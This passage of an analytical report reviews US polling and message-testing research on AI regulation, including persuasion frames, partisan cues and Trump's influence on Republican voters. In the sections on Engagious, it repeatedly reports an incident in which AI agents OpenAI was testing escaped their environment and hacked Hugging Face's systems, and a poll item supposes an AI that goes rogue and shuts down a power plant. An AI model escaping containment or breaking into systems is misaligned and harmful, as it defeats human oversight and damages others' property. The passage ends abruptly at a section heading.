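Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. The three messages about children had the most similar scores, so the theme seems to work in different wordings. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk scored lowest overall. According to the paper's abstract, it was the weakest theme across all demographics, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

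Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by saying that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more easily with things they can connect to their own lives. They add that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the news widely covered teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did move the public, but the researchers argue that this was because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, whereas nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

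The ranking supports their advice only in part. When respondents have to choose a least compelling message, some theme must finish last, even if all six would persuade people. The survey had no control group, so it can't show that an extinction message leaves opinions unchanged. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could lower its score a lot. Mental health did poorly largely because respondents disliked one line about an AI therapist, and without it the theme scored about average.

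In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about AI taking jobs but rarely saw this as a political issue, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck from the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research, suggests messages that could avoid this problem. In its survey of 6,594 people in March 2026, 56 percent were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year, but 79 percent were concerned about young people finding fewer jobs, and 79 percent also worried that the government had no plan to protect workers. A message about young people's jobs or the lack of a government plan therefore has a larger audience than one about the listener's own job, and it calls for government action. These results also don't fit well with the theory that people respond mainly to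 what affects them personally.

Concern about jobs and children may not lead to the rules that Trippenbach and colleagues want. They expect it to make AI a more important political issue and so create demand for measures against severe risks too. But a legislature could respond with age limits on chatbots and money for retraining workers, without regulating the most powerful systems. And although harm to children gives voters a reason to want an American law, it gives them no obvious reason to want similar rules to bind China.

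### Describing AI as a tool that people control

The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, also advises against leading with extinction, but for a different reason. It thinks fear of a machine takeover makes it harder for people to see AI as something humans design and can govern. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends starting with a plain definition of AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data and isn't aware or conscious as humans are. It then advises campaigners to explain that AI "echoes" the biases of the society that produced the data, and that powerful companies control how it develops.

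FrameWorks Institute ran a larger study than Trippenbach and colleagues. According to its methods supplement, 8,255 people took part in the research, 7,867 of them in three randomized survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. People in the treatment groups had to keep a short message on screen for at least 30 seconds, while a control group went straight to the questions. This design let FrameWorks measure changes in belief, which Trippenbach and colleagues could not do by ranking messages.

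The changes were small. A message comparing AI to an amplifier lowered belief that AI is unbiased by about 4 percent compared with the control group. A message comparing AI to an echo raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by less than 2 percent, which is too little to distinguish from chance. When that message also mentioned the control that powerful people have, agreement rose by 6.5 percent.

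The charts that FrameWorks uses to support its recommendations show effects only on beliefs about AI, mainly whether it is biased and whether it needs humans. The experiments also included questions about policies, such as letting citizens sue AI companies, but the charts don't show effects on those answers. A later guide for campaigners, FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), claims that talking about power increases support for regulation. The research brief supports this claim with interviews conducted before and after a message, in which participants began to suggest solutions such as stricter rules for the industry. Interviews like these can't show how many people would change their minds.

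About 40 percent of participants in each experiment were Republicans or leaned Republican, but FrameWorks reported no results by party. This is a serious gap because most of the messages in the second and third experiments said that AI does most harm to "Black, Brown, and low-income communities". The wording may work with supporters of the "progressive movements" the guide is for, but the published results give no evidence that it would persuade populist conservatives.

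The advice is also dated, because the experiments ended a few months after ChatGPT appeared, when many people had never used a chatbot. In the focus groups and interviews, participants who feared that AI might "take over" seemed reassured to hear that it has no consciousness. But a system doesn't need consciousness to break into a company's computers, and voters who have read about AI agents doing so may be harder to reassure. Calming the fear of a takeover could make sense for a campaign about biased hiring software, but a campaign for limits on the most advanced systems would be giving up its main argument.

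### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Some critics think extinction warnings do harm by drawing attention away from problems that already exist. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on risk assessment, recounts that the editors of *Nature* called for an end to talk of a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks, and described such talk as fearmongering.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who came from the United States and Britain according to DIZH, a digitalization initiative of Zurich's universities. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented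 AI as a potential catastrophe, as a cause of harm today, or as a source of benefits.

Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones, which matches the American ranking of messages. Warnings of catastrophe did not reduce their concern about present harms. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'" and that people need to understand both kinds of risk. The forum post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the study to support the stronger claim that one worry about AI usually reinforces another. The experiments don't establish that, because their result would still hold if concern about present harms had stayed exactly the same.

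Messages about extinction seem to be less compelling than messages about jobs or children, which matters for a campaign with only 30 seconds of advertising. A campaign with time for more than one argument needn't worry that mentioning extinction will distract people from those concerns. But Hoes and Gilardi's experiments used headlines, and a political movement that spent years on extinction might still neglect other problems, regardless of what its audience thought.

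### Executives' warnings and a real incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with warnings from heads of AI companies that their own technology could be catastrophic. Company heads have often given such warnings, and campaigners like to quote them. They look persuasive because a company seems to have little reason to call its product dangerous. Engagious, a research firm, ran separate focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, first on July 28 and 29, 2026, and again on August 13 and 20.

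The first-round script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a real event from July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their closed environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the new script made risks that had sounded like conjecture seem real, and it had a "sizable persuasive effect".

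The comparison is suggestive, but it wasn't an experiment. Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had failed because users didn't think it applied to them, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. It also admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have contributed to the warmer response, and so could two more weeks of news. The summary gives no dial scores or number of participants, so the only evidence for the size of the effect is Engagious' judgment.

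Trippenbach and colleagues feared that films such as *The Terminator* make AI risk sound like entertainment. Engagious' participants brought up the same film, along with *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, but Engagious thought the references helped by giving them something familiar to compare the danger with. Perhaps fiction helps once people know that something similar has happened, but makes persuasion harder when it is all they have to go on.

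It is less clear why the executives failed to persuade conservatives. Conservatives may distrust the three men, or they may have found the danger implausible no matter who described it. In a March 2026 Blue Rose Research survey of 2,716 people, 67 percent distrusted assurances from government and technology leaders that AI would not cause widespread job losses, and 26 percent trusted them. But people who distrust such assurances because they think executives hide bad news might well believe executives who warn of danger. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to give randomly chosen groups the same warning attributed to different people, including someone conservatives admire.

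Until somebody does that, campaigners who want conservative support would do better to start with the event than with the executives. Listeners don't have to trust Altman to believe an account of a break-in, although they still have to trust whoever is telling it.

### Rival statements and candidates' positions

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey of almost 6,200 people by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposes federal preemption of state AI laws. The survey combined a national sample with larger samples from Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan, all solidly Republican states except Michigan. Respondents read five statements about AI in random order without being told who had made them.

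| Statement | Speaker (hidden from respondents) | Agree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | Pope Leo XIV | 60 |
| AI works against the working man and installs a rich elite | Josh Hawley | 44 |
| Faster scientific progress from AI will greatly improve life | Sam Altman | 38 |
| The country must cut red tape to help its AI companies win | David Sacks | 35 |
| Developing AI is a moral obligation | Marc Andreessen | 32 |

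These ratings come from voters as a whole, and the statements differ in too many ways to show which framing made the difference. Few people would argue against moral discernment, so the response to Hawley's attack on the elite is more informative. His statement is harsh and easy to reject, yet it drew more agreement than any of the optimistic statements, though not a majority. Altman's did best of the optimistic statements, with 18 percent disagreeing, compared with 31 percent for Andreessen's. Voters seem to accept praise for AI more readily when it is about science than when it makes development a duty.

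Engagious also tested an optimistic script. Participants did not believe its claims about longer lives, abundant food and economic growth, and they doubted that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an endlessly patient tutor for children. A more modest script about medical research might have done better, so the industry may still have a persuasive case.

Toscano and Stone's survey also included an experiment. Each respondent heard about a candidate for Congress, randomly described as a Democrat or a Republican, who held one of three randomly assigned positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI regulation, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centers. This random assignment let the researchers compare the positions fairly. Respondents then said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate.

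Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates with both Trump and Harris voters. Supporting preemption of state AI laws hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump had done best, including among Republican voters. In Democratic states, however, Republican voters favored Republican candidates who supported preemption. The researchers attributed this difference to local politics. Conservatives in Democratic states probably expect Democrats to write their state's AI laws, while those in Tennessee expect the laws to come from people they voted for. If so, a message about states' rights will appeal to some Republicans and put off others, depending on which party governs their state.

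The Institute for Family Studies' summary, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, overstates the result when it says that these voters "will oppose" Republican candidates who want to accelerate AI. Respondents answered a question about an imaginary candidate with one known position, but real candidates also have views on immigration, taxes and abortion. Toscano and Stone themselves advise treating such reports of vote switching skeptically.

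### The sequence Engagious recommends

From its focus groups, Engagious drew a four-part script that it says works with men and women of both ideologies:

1. Present harms: jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and loss of privacy.
2. A real incident, namely the attack on Hugging Face.
3. Future dangers: people using AI to cause catastrophes or to control others, and AI itself threatening humans.
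4. Specific rules: government tests, compulsory incident reports, an off switch, tighter controls on chip exports, freedom for states to legislate if Congress doesn't, and more say for citizens over data centers.

The other studies support the opening most clearly. Jobs and children ranked highest in the study by Trippenbach and colleagues, and participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments worried more about immediate harms than about extinction.

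The evidence for building a message around an incident is less direct. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid examples because people judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Their example, a teenager's suicide, is much closer to family life than an attack on a software company, and no published test compares the two. Engagious' script, in which a model escapes, hacks and deceives, also conflicts with FrameWorks' advice that campaigners never describe AI as having intentions of its own. A campaigner could address this by including the people involved, such as the engineers who set up the test and the executives who decided what safeguards it needed. Populist voters might also prefer that version because it gives them someone to blame.

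The studies disagree most about future dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues would leave extinction out of messages, and FrameWorks would push it into the background. Toscano and Stone found that catastrophic harm can win as much support for penalties as harm to a child when a question makes it concrete. They asked voters whether companies should face major penalties in five situations. Seventy percent said yes if an AI system persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70 percent if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69 percent if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Only 43 percent wanted penalties for wrong answers to a student's homework questions. In the Republican states, support for penalties in the suicide, terrorism and power plant cases tended to be above the national average. The terrorism and power plant cases fall short of human extinction but go well beyond everyday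 harm. The scale of a danger may put voters off less than being unable to picture it or see who would be responsible.

In Engagious' first round, participants supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. This complicates its advice, because it means the incident and the future dangers weren't needed to win agreement with the rules. They might make people care more, or keep them from changing sides when an opponent says that rules eliminate jobs, but Engagious reported no test of either effect, or of the parts in a different order. The sequence is a reasonable hypothesis from people who watched the reactions closely, and a randomized survey could test it cheaply.

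The case for ending with specific rules is stronger. According to Engagious, conservatives who had heard about the risks were "grudgingly willing" to accept government regulation, but they preferred particular measures to the idea of "more regulation" because they mistrust bureaucracy. Polls on AI policy also show more agreement between the parties on particular safeguards than on regulation in general. Liberals liked the specific rules but worried that companies would ignore them or that officials would enforce them badly, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators". Proposals for independent auditors or a right to sue might address both groups' concerns, since neither relies entirely on a federal agency.

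### Frames that unite the camps and frames that divide them

The table combines results from the few tests that allow a direct comparison between the political camps. Its figures come from surveys. Its Engagious entries describe focus groups, so they show the direction of a response but not its size.

| Frame | Trump voters or conservatives | Harris voters or liberals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
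| Help workers, even if it limits technology companies' profits | 50% chose this, 24% chose helping companies outcompete the world | 67% and 15% | Blue Rose Research |
| Make companies liable for harm to children | More likely to support the candidate | More likely to support the candidate | Toscano and Stone |
| AI is dehumanizing | Scored well | Scored slightly better | Engagious |
| America is rigged for the elite | 41% agreed, 47% said it was mostly fair | 88% and 6% | Blue Rose Research |
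| China could use advanced chips against the United States | More concerned | Less concerned | Engagious |
| "More regulation" in general | Mistrusted bureaucracy | Doubted enforcement | Engagious |

Jobs and children are again the safest subjects. The wording of Blue Rose's question on workers favored the answer it got, because the alternative described companies profiting "while eliminating jobs in the US". Even so, only about a quarter of Trump voters chose American leadership in AI, and another quarter were not sure.

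Bannon and Sanders both attack the elite, but such attacks unite voters less than populist rhetoric suggests. In Blue Rose's December 2025 survey, more Trump voters thought the country was mostly fair than thought it was rigged. Many may have heard "rigged" as criticism of Trump, who was in office. Criticism aimed more narrowly at technology companies does better. Forty-six percent of Trump voters said that these companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should pay for the jobs it eliminates, while 30 percent would let them earn whatever the market allows.

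Inequality is a weaker theme for the same reason. It did poorly in the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, and in polls it worries Democrats much more than Republicans. The environment also matters more to Democrats, so it probably divides voters too. But opposition to data centers has grown in both parties. Engagious presents data centers as a matter of local control, and a message about that or about electricity bills may persuade conservatives who would be put off by one about the climate.

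Competition with China can be used to argue for or against regulating AI. Engagious found that conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips, which is a reason to support export controls. The same worry led some conservative men to ask what would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, though most of them favored a binding international agreement.

Blue Rose has the most direct evidence that a message about AI can change political preferences, but the change it measured favored one party, which is awkward for anyone trying to build a cross-party coalition. The firm combined in-survey experiments on more than 1,000 social-media-style videos from January 2025 to March 2026 and measured how much each one increased support for Democrats. Videos with a populist message about AI increased it more than videos on any other topic. One example ended by saying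 of the other side, "They work for the bots. We work for you." It predicted that AI would eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years and promised new jobs, health care and secure housing, paid for by corporations and billionaires.

A video like that makes so many promises that it is impossible to say how much of its effect came from what it said about AI. The measure is also a poor guide to building a coalition, because a message that wins votes for Democrats by presenting Republicans as servants of the AI companies gives Republican politicians a reason to reject whatever it proposes. For a joint bill, a less persuasive message may be better if both parties can use it without attacking each other.

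Siyu Wang of Villanova University has designed an experiment that could explain why some frames appeal to voters in different parties. The registration, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), describes a plan to randomly assign participants to think about their economic group, their cultural group, or neither. All participants would then divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different consequences of AI. If thinking about economic identity brought people from opposed cultural groups closer together, that would support leading with jobs. But with 600 to 800 participants, the study could reliably detect only differences between identity groups of about half a standard deviation or more, and the effects FrameWorks measured appear to be far smaller.

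## Experiments on whether voters follow their party's leader

Most tests of messages about AI don't tell respondents where Trump stands on the proposal, though voters in a real campaign would usually know. Experiments on other issues show that many Republicans change their answer about a policy once they read Trump's position, whether he supports or opposes it. There appears to be no published experiment that does the same for AI policy. For now, any estimate of how far Trump could lower or raise Republican support for AI rules has to rely on those experiments and on what happened after he dismissed the warnings about AI as a "hoax" in September 2026.

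### How elite cues work

For a voter who has never thought about whether the government should audit AI models, adopting a trusted politician's view is much quicker than reading up on the subject. This is often sensible, because someone who has agreed with Trump on taxes and immigration has some reason to expect to agree with him on audits. But a voter can also follow Trump out of loyalty alone, and would then have backed the opposite position just as readily had he taken it.

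A leader's cues should have the most effect on new and technical issues, because people have few opinions of their own about them. Someone who has argued about abortion for thirty years has reasons ready and friends who would notice a change of mind, but hardly anyone is in that position on model audits. This argument is weaker for AI as a whole, since by 2026 many voters had used a chatbot at work, worried about a child who used one, or heard that a data center might be built nearby.

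### Trump on both sides of the same policy

When a Republican president backs a tax cut and Republican voters agree with him, they may be following him or they may have wanted the tax cut anyway. Trump is unusually useful for separating these explanations because he has taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) showed survey respondents Trump's real liberal and conservative statements and measured how their own answers changed. Voters guided by conservative principles should accept the conservative statements and resist the liberal ones.

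Many accepted either. Those most likely to do so were strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics, and people who called themselves conservatives. The result for conservatives is surprising, and Barber and Pope concluded that many people call themselves conservative more out of loyalty to a group than out of principle. The result for people with little political knowledge fits the idea that cues matter most where people know least, though knowing little about politics in general differs from knowing little about one new issue.

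A second experiment gives the clearest effect sizes. Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, asked 978 people shortly before the November 2018 elections how much they cared about each of 20 issues. After the elections, they asked the same people for their positions on those issues. For each question, they randomly assigned respondents to see no cue, a liberal position attributed to Trump, or a conservative position attributed to him. Supporting the liberal position scored 1, opposing it −1, and "don't know" 0.

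The liberal cue raised the average score by 0.32 among Republicans who did not care about an issue at all, and by 0.22 among those who cared very much. If one person in a hundred switches from opposing a policy to supporting it, the average rises by 0.02, so these effects are equivalent to 16 and 11 people in a hundred switching to support. The conservative cue lowered the average score by 0.06 among Republicans who did not care at all and by 0.18 among those who cared very much, which is equivalent to 3 and 9 people in a hundred switching to opposition. The 0.06 drop could be due to chance.

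Caring about an issue weakened a cue that went against the party's usual ideology by about 30 percent, but made a cue in the usual direction about three times as strong. Both figures are rough because the margins of error are wide. Barber and Pope attribute this difference to people welcoming information that fits their beliefs and resisting information that doesn't.

Either half of that result could apply to AI. Republicans have traditionally opposed regulation, so those who care most about AI might be the quickest to follow Trump in opposing AI rules. But most Republicans already say they want safety rules for AI, so his opposition may conflict with their beliefs. Barber and Pope classified the cues by party ideology, not by each respondent's prior views, so their results can't show which half applies.

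The effect of the cue depended on how important the issue was to each respondent personally, and its importance to the public in general made no difference. More news coverage of AI may therefore do little to make Republicans independent of Trump unless they also come to care about AI themselves.

### What Trump's endorsement is worth

In October 2025, Politico and the polling firm Public First tried to measure the appeal of political endorsements. According to Newsmax, a conservative outlet, they showed 2,051 adults pairs of imaginary bills. Respondents saw only a measurable effect of each bill, such as a change in taxes, jobs or grocery prices, and whether Trump, Republican lawmakers or Democrats supported or opposed it. The design resembles a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature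 affects the choice. The pollsters worked out how large a tax increase would cancel the appeal of an endorsement.

For Trump's voters, his support was worth about $65 a month in higher taxes, while support from other Republican lawmakers was worth $27. People who had voted for Kamala Harris would accept $61 in higher taxes for a bill that Democrats backed, and would support one that Trump backed only if it cut their taxes by at least $33. The $65 and $61 figures are nearly the same, although Newsmax presented the poll as evidence that Trump's supporters are much more committed than Democrats. The difference between Trump and other Republicans is more important for AI regulation, because it suggests that a senator such as Josh Hawley would have trouble persuading Republicans to support a bill that Trump opposed.

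Respondents did not pay any tax, and promising $65 in a survey is easy. They also did not know what the bills were for, so they had little to go on except the endorsement. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much Trump could sway voters on a policy they understand.

A second experiment, which Newsmax reported in December 2025, did describe the policies. Politico and Public First showed Trump and Harris voters the same proposals, labeled at random as coming either from Democrats or from Trump and the Republicans. Support changed by 20 to 30 points depending on the label. Republican support for forgiving student loans rose to 50 percent when the plan was labeled as Trump's, almost as high as support among Democrats, and the results for a higher minimum wage were similar. But half of Republicans still did not support loan forgiveness under Trump's label, so Newsmax went too far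 in concluding that "the substance didn’t matter".

The swings are also larger than the effect of either label alone, because they compare a Republican label with a Democratic one rather than with no label. If each label produced half the swing, Trump's name would account for 10 to 15 points, close to the 11 to 16 that Barber and Pope measured for his liberal positions.

When Trump's name was attached to policies that the left traditionally favors, more Republicans supported them and most Democrats still did. But Democrats supported a 10 percent income tax cut when it was presented as a Democratic proposal and opposed it when it was presented as a Republican one. AI regulation is more popular with Democrats, so responses to it would probably follow the same pattern as responses to the student loan policy. If so, a bill requiring safety tests would gain much support from Trump's endorsement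 and lose little on the left, while the same bill under a Democratic label would lose Republicans who like its contents.

### An illustration with a 61 percent majority

In the October 2026 poll of likely voters in Georgia, 61 percent of Republicans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. The table applies Barber and Pope's measured effects to that figure as an illustration, not a forecast. It counts all other Republicans as opposed, and counts anyone whose view shifts as switching sides completely.

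| Trump's position | How much respondents care | Change in average score | Change in support (points) | Resulting support (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes regulation | Not at all | −0.06 | −3 | 58 |
| Opposes regulation | Very much | −0.18 | −9 | 52 |
| Supports regulation | Very much | +0.22 | +11 | 72 |
| Supports regulation | Not at all | +0.32 | +16 | 77 |

On these assumptions, a narrow majority of Republicans would remain supportive despite Trump's opposition. Barber and Pope's margin of error for Republicans who care very much would put support between about 48 and 56 percent. The result depends even more on the assumption that the people who moved switched sides. If they became undecided instead, the same change in the average score would reduce support by 18 points, to 43 percent.

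The Georgia poll came after Trump's statements in September, so some Republicans may already have changed their minds. In that case, subtracting the effect again would count it twice. The finding that Trump's support would add more than his opposition would take away is perhaps more useful to campaigners. Persuading him, or people he listens to, could increase support more than any of the message changes that researchers have tested so far.

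### What an experiment on AI would need

The closest published work on AI varies a party's conduct rather than its policy position. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), a registered experiment, respondents read about deceptive AI use by either Democratic or Republican candidates, then answered questions about their attitudes, including support for AI rules. This design can show whether partisans excuse their own side, but a Republican who reads about a misleading Republican advertisement does not learn the party's position on AI regulation. Toscano and Stone varied the party of an imaginary candidate, but they measured willingness to vote for the candidate rather than opinions about policy.

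Voters can also take cues from interest groups. In hypothetical contests described in *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), respondents were much less likely to choose a candidate whose backers wanted looser AI rules than one whose backers wanted stricter ones. An endorsement can therefore put voters off, but this result doesn't separate their reaction to the policy from their reaction to the people promoting it.

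To test Trump's influence directly, researchers would show every respondent the same proposal, such as compulsory testing of advanced models before release, in the same words. Some would read that Trump supports it, some that he opposes it, and some nothing about him. Researchers wouldn't have to invent either position, because he has argued on Fox News for AI safeguards and has also called the warnings about AI a hoax. The same kind of inconsistency made Barber and Pope's method possible.

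At least one more version should have Trump opposing the proposal and a Republican such as Hawley supporting it. Republican voters actually face this disagreement, and Barber and Pope cite work by Alexander Agadjanian in which conflicting information from within a party weakened the effect of cues. A version with a Democratic sponsor would show how much support a bill loses just because of who introduced it.

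If about 60 percent of Republicans support testing to begin with, detecting a five-point effect four times out of five would take a sample of roughly 1,500 Republicans for each version, or 7,500 for five versions. Detecting a ten-point effect would take only about 375 per version. Some weeks before the experiment, researchers should also measure how much participants care about AI. They should ask what participants already know of Trump's position, because a group that reads nothing about Trump in the experiment may still have heard him on the news, and they should question participants again later.

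### Trump's rejection of guardrails in September 2026

Events in September 2026 provided a rough substitute for that experiment. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) reported that, as AI executives and researchers called for a slowdown, Trump dismissed the dangers as a "hoax", argued against comprehensive federal regulation, and posted that regulation would put American AI at a disadvantage to China. Asked about the warnings on September 13, he said AI was "going to be more good than bad by a lot", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Favorite CNN Star Reveals His Latest Polling Disaster*.

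Not every Republican candidate agreed. Mike Rogers, the party's nominee for the Senate in Michigan, had called for a "national security framework" and for slowing AI development so that the government could catch up. His opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, cited Trump's statements and argued that Rogers would do whatever Trump wanted. ABC News found no public reply from Rogers. In Texas, Ken Paxton campaigned on his lawsuits against social media companies and on restricting chatbots that talk to children, but he took no position on the risks from the most advanced systems. With this approach, a candidate could appeal to voters who distrust technology companies without contradicting the president.

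The best available before-and-after comparison of Republican voters uses Quinnipiac's March poll and the October poll by ABC News and its partners. The share of Republicans who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI fell from 59 to 54 percent, about the drop one would expect from the illustration above. But the share of Democrats who said so fell by eight points, and Democrats don't take their opinions from Trump, so it is more likely that the polls differed in method or wording.

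These polls show that Trump did not talk most Republicans out of wanting more regulation. He may still have lowered Republican support by several points, because results differ by that much between pollsters. Even steady support would not prove that his words had no influence, because news about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems was pushing opinion toward regulation at the same time and could have offset them.

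Trump's position also became less clear before the October polls. On September 29 he signed the self-policing accord, so a loyal Republican could have heard either that the danger was a hoax or that the president was dealing with it.

The behavior of Republican candidates is also hard to interpret, because one who departed from Trump on AI in September may have had reasons unrelated to AI for wanting to look independent. Fortune (2026) reported in late August, before the argument over a slowdown, that a few Republicans had quietly begun to distance themselves from Trump after winning their primaries. Most still embraced him, despite poor approval ratings, inflation and an unpopular war with Iran.

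Ratings of Trump's performance are a different measure. In March, the share of Americans who said he had handled AI well was about 25 points below the share who said he had handled it poorly, according to University of Massachusetts Amherst polling cited by The Daily Beast. In September the gap was 34 points. The September figures were public by the 14th, so respondents had answered before most of the month's argument. The Los Angeles Times reported that in the later Associated Press and NORC poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. These figures cover all adults, so Democrats and independents could produce them without any Republican changing sides.

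Many Republicans still seem willing to believe that AI could be dangerous, despite Trump's "hoax" claim. A poll of likely voters released on October 8 found that 59 percent of Republicans in Iowa, 60 percent in Michigan and 54 percent in Ohio agreed that AI could eventually pose a risk to humanity's survival, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*. However, one of the poll's sponsors, Guardrails Action, campaigns for strict AI rules, and respondents could agree that AI "could eventually" pose such a risk without being very worried about it.

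A panel would give much better evidence, because the same Republicans would answer the same question before and after Trump spoke. If the Annenberg Public Policy Center went back to the people it had questioned in both the spring and the summer, it could compare those who had heard Trump's statements with those who had not. People who follow Trump closely would still differ from the rest in other ways, though.

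### When Trump's supporters don't follow him

Data centers are the clearest AI-related issue on which Republicans have disagreed with Trump. Their opposition to local data centers rose sharply between Annenberg's two surveys, while Trump was promoting construction. He became harsher toward opponents after the surveys. In August he wrote that communities opposing data centers "want to be backwards and poor", ABC News reported, and in September he told Fox News that "stupid people" did not want them, according to The Daily Beast.

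Several things made his message easy to resist. People can see a proposed building site and read their own electricity bill, so they don't need a politician to tell them how a data center would affect them. Other Republicans also made it acceptable to disagree with him. Rogers wanted a one-year moratorium on new data centers in Michigan, and Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored a bill to make data centers pay for the utilities they use.

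Tariffs divided Trump's voters for a similar reason, since people notice prices. Mahoning Matters, an Ohio news site, reported that in a June 2025 poll of 2,276 adults by Politico and Public First, a sizable share of his voters had reservations about his tariffs, especially those on China. "It’s rare to find things which divide Trump’s base at the moment," said Seb Wride, Public First's head of research. Voters who are hostile to China can evidently still have doubts about a policy aimed at it.

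A leader's cue also has to reach voters, as the tax law that Trump calls his "big beautiful bill" shows. Only about a quarter of his 2024 voters believed the law had given the working class big tax breaks, according to The New Republic's *MAGA Either Hates Trump's Signature Bill—or Has Never Heard of It*. Almost half of all Americans could not explain the law or had not heard of it, and Trump rarely mentioned it in his speeches. Because his voters seldom heard him defend the law, their doubts about it are not really the revolt that the headline suggests.

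Republicans seem most likely to resist Trump when they can judge an issue from their own experience and when other Republicans they trust disagree with him. Disagreement within the party over AI began well before September. In November 2025, Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* described Republicans as openly split over his renewed attempt to block state AI laws. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed that attempt and tried to pass his own safeguards. Politico reported that the Trump administration told Republican legislators in Utah that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill.

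Personal experience is much less help to voters in judging rules for the most advanced models. Parents can see what a chatbot says to their child, but no voter can check whether a company tested a new system properly before releasing it. On that question Republicans depend on other people's accounts, and most of them trust Trump's. He could probably persuade more of them to drop their support for compulsory model audits than to accept a data center next door.

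## What lawmakers say about AI and how they vote

Republicans in office disagree about AI, so Republican voters who look to politicians for guidance get conflicting advice. In surveys, officials from the two parties held similar views on how dangerous AI is but differed more on what to do about it. Congress twice declined to override state AI laws in 2025. By early December 2026, it had not passed a law on testing the most advanced systems. The cross-party bills that had got furthest were about chip sales to China, children's safety and electricity costs.

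### Surveys of local officials and state legislators

Local elected officials became much more favorable to AI regulation after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, narrowing the partisan gap from 32 points to 16. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35 to 55 percent. The researchers could not rule out that other events that year contributed to these changes.

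Local Democratic and Republican officials gave similar answers about most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were more favorable to most of the specific policies, including rules to make sure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Voters of the two parties, by contrast, disagree least about particular safeguards and most about whether the government has done enough. Some of the policies put to officials, such as higher corporate taxes and a universal basic income, were partisan long before anyone connected them with AI, which may explain part of the difference. Officials may also think harder than voters about who would pay for a rule and enforce it.

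Just over half of the officials felt they knew too little to make decisions about AI, so many of their opinions were probably not firm. Both surveys were also done before Trump returned to office and backed fast development, so the 68 percent figure reflects what local Republicans thought without a Republican president arguing against that view.

State legislators have more power over AI companies, but the evidence about their opinions is more limited. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices, a response rate of about 2 percent. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators. In other ways, such as gender and years in office, the sample resembled legislators as a whole. But legislators who answer an email about AI policy are probably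 more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

Sixty-five percent of the legislators thought it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and the parties did not differ significantly. This is limited evidence of agreement, because with about 84 Republicans and 43 Democrats in the sample, the gap between them would have to be around 18 points to be statistically significant. The parties differed by more than that over how to regulate. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most of the other Republicans wanted less formal oversight, and only 8 percent of Republicans would have left the industry to regulate itself.

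### What makes an AI bill partisan

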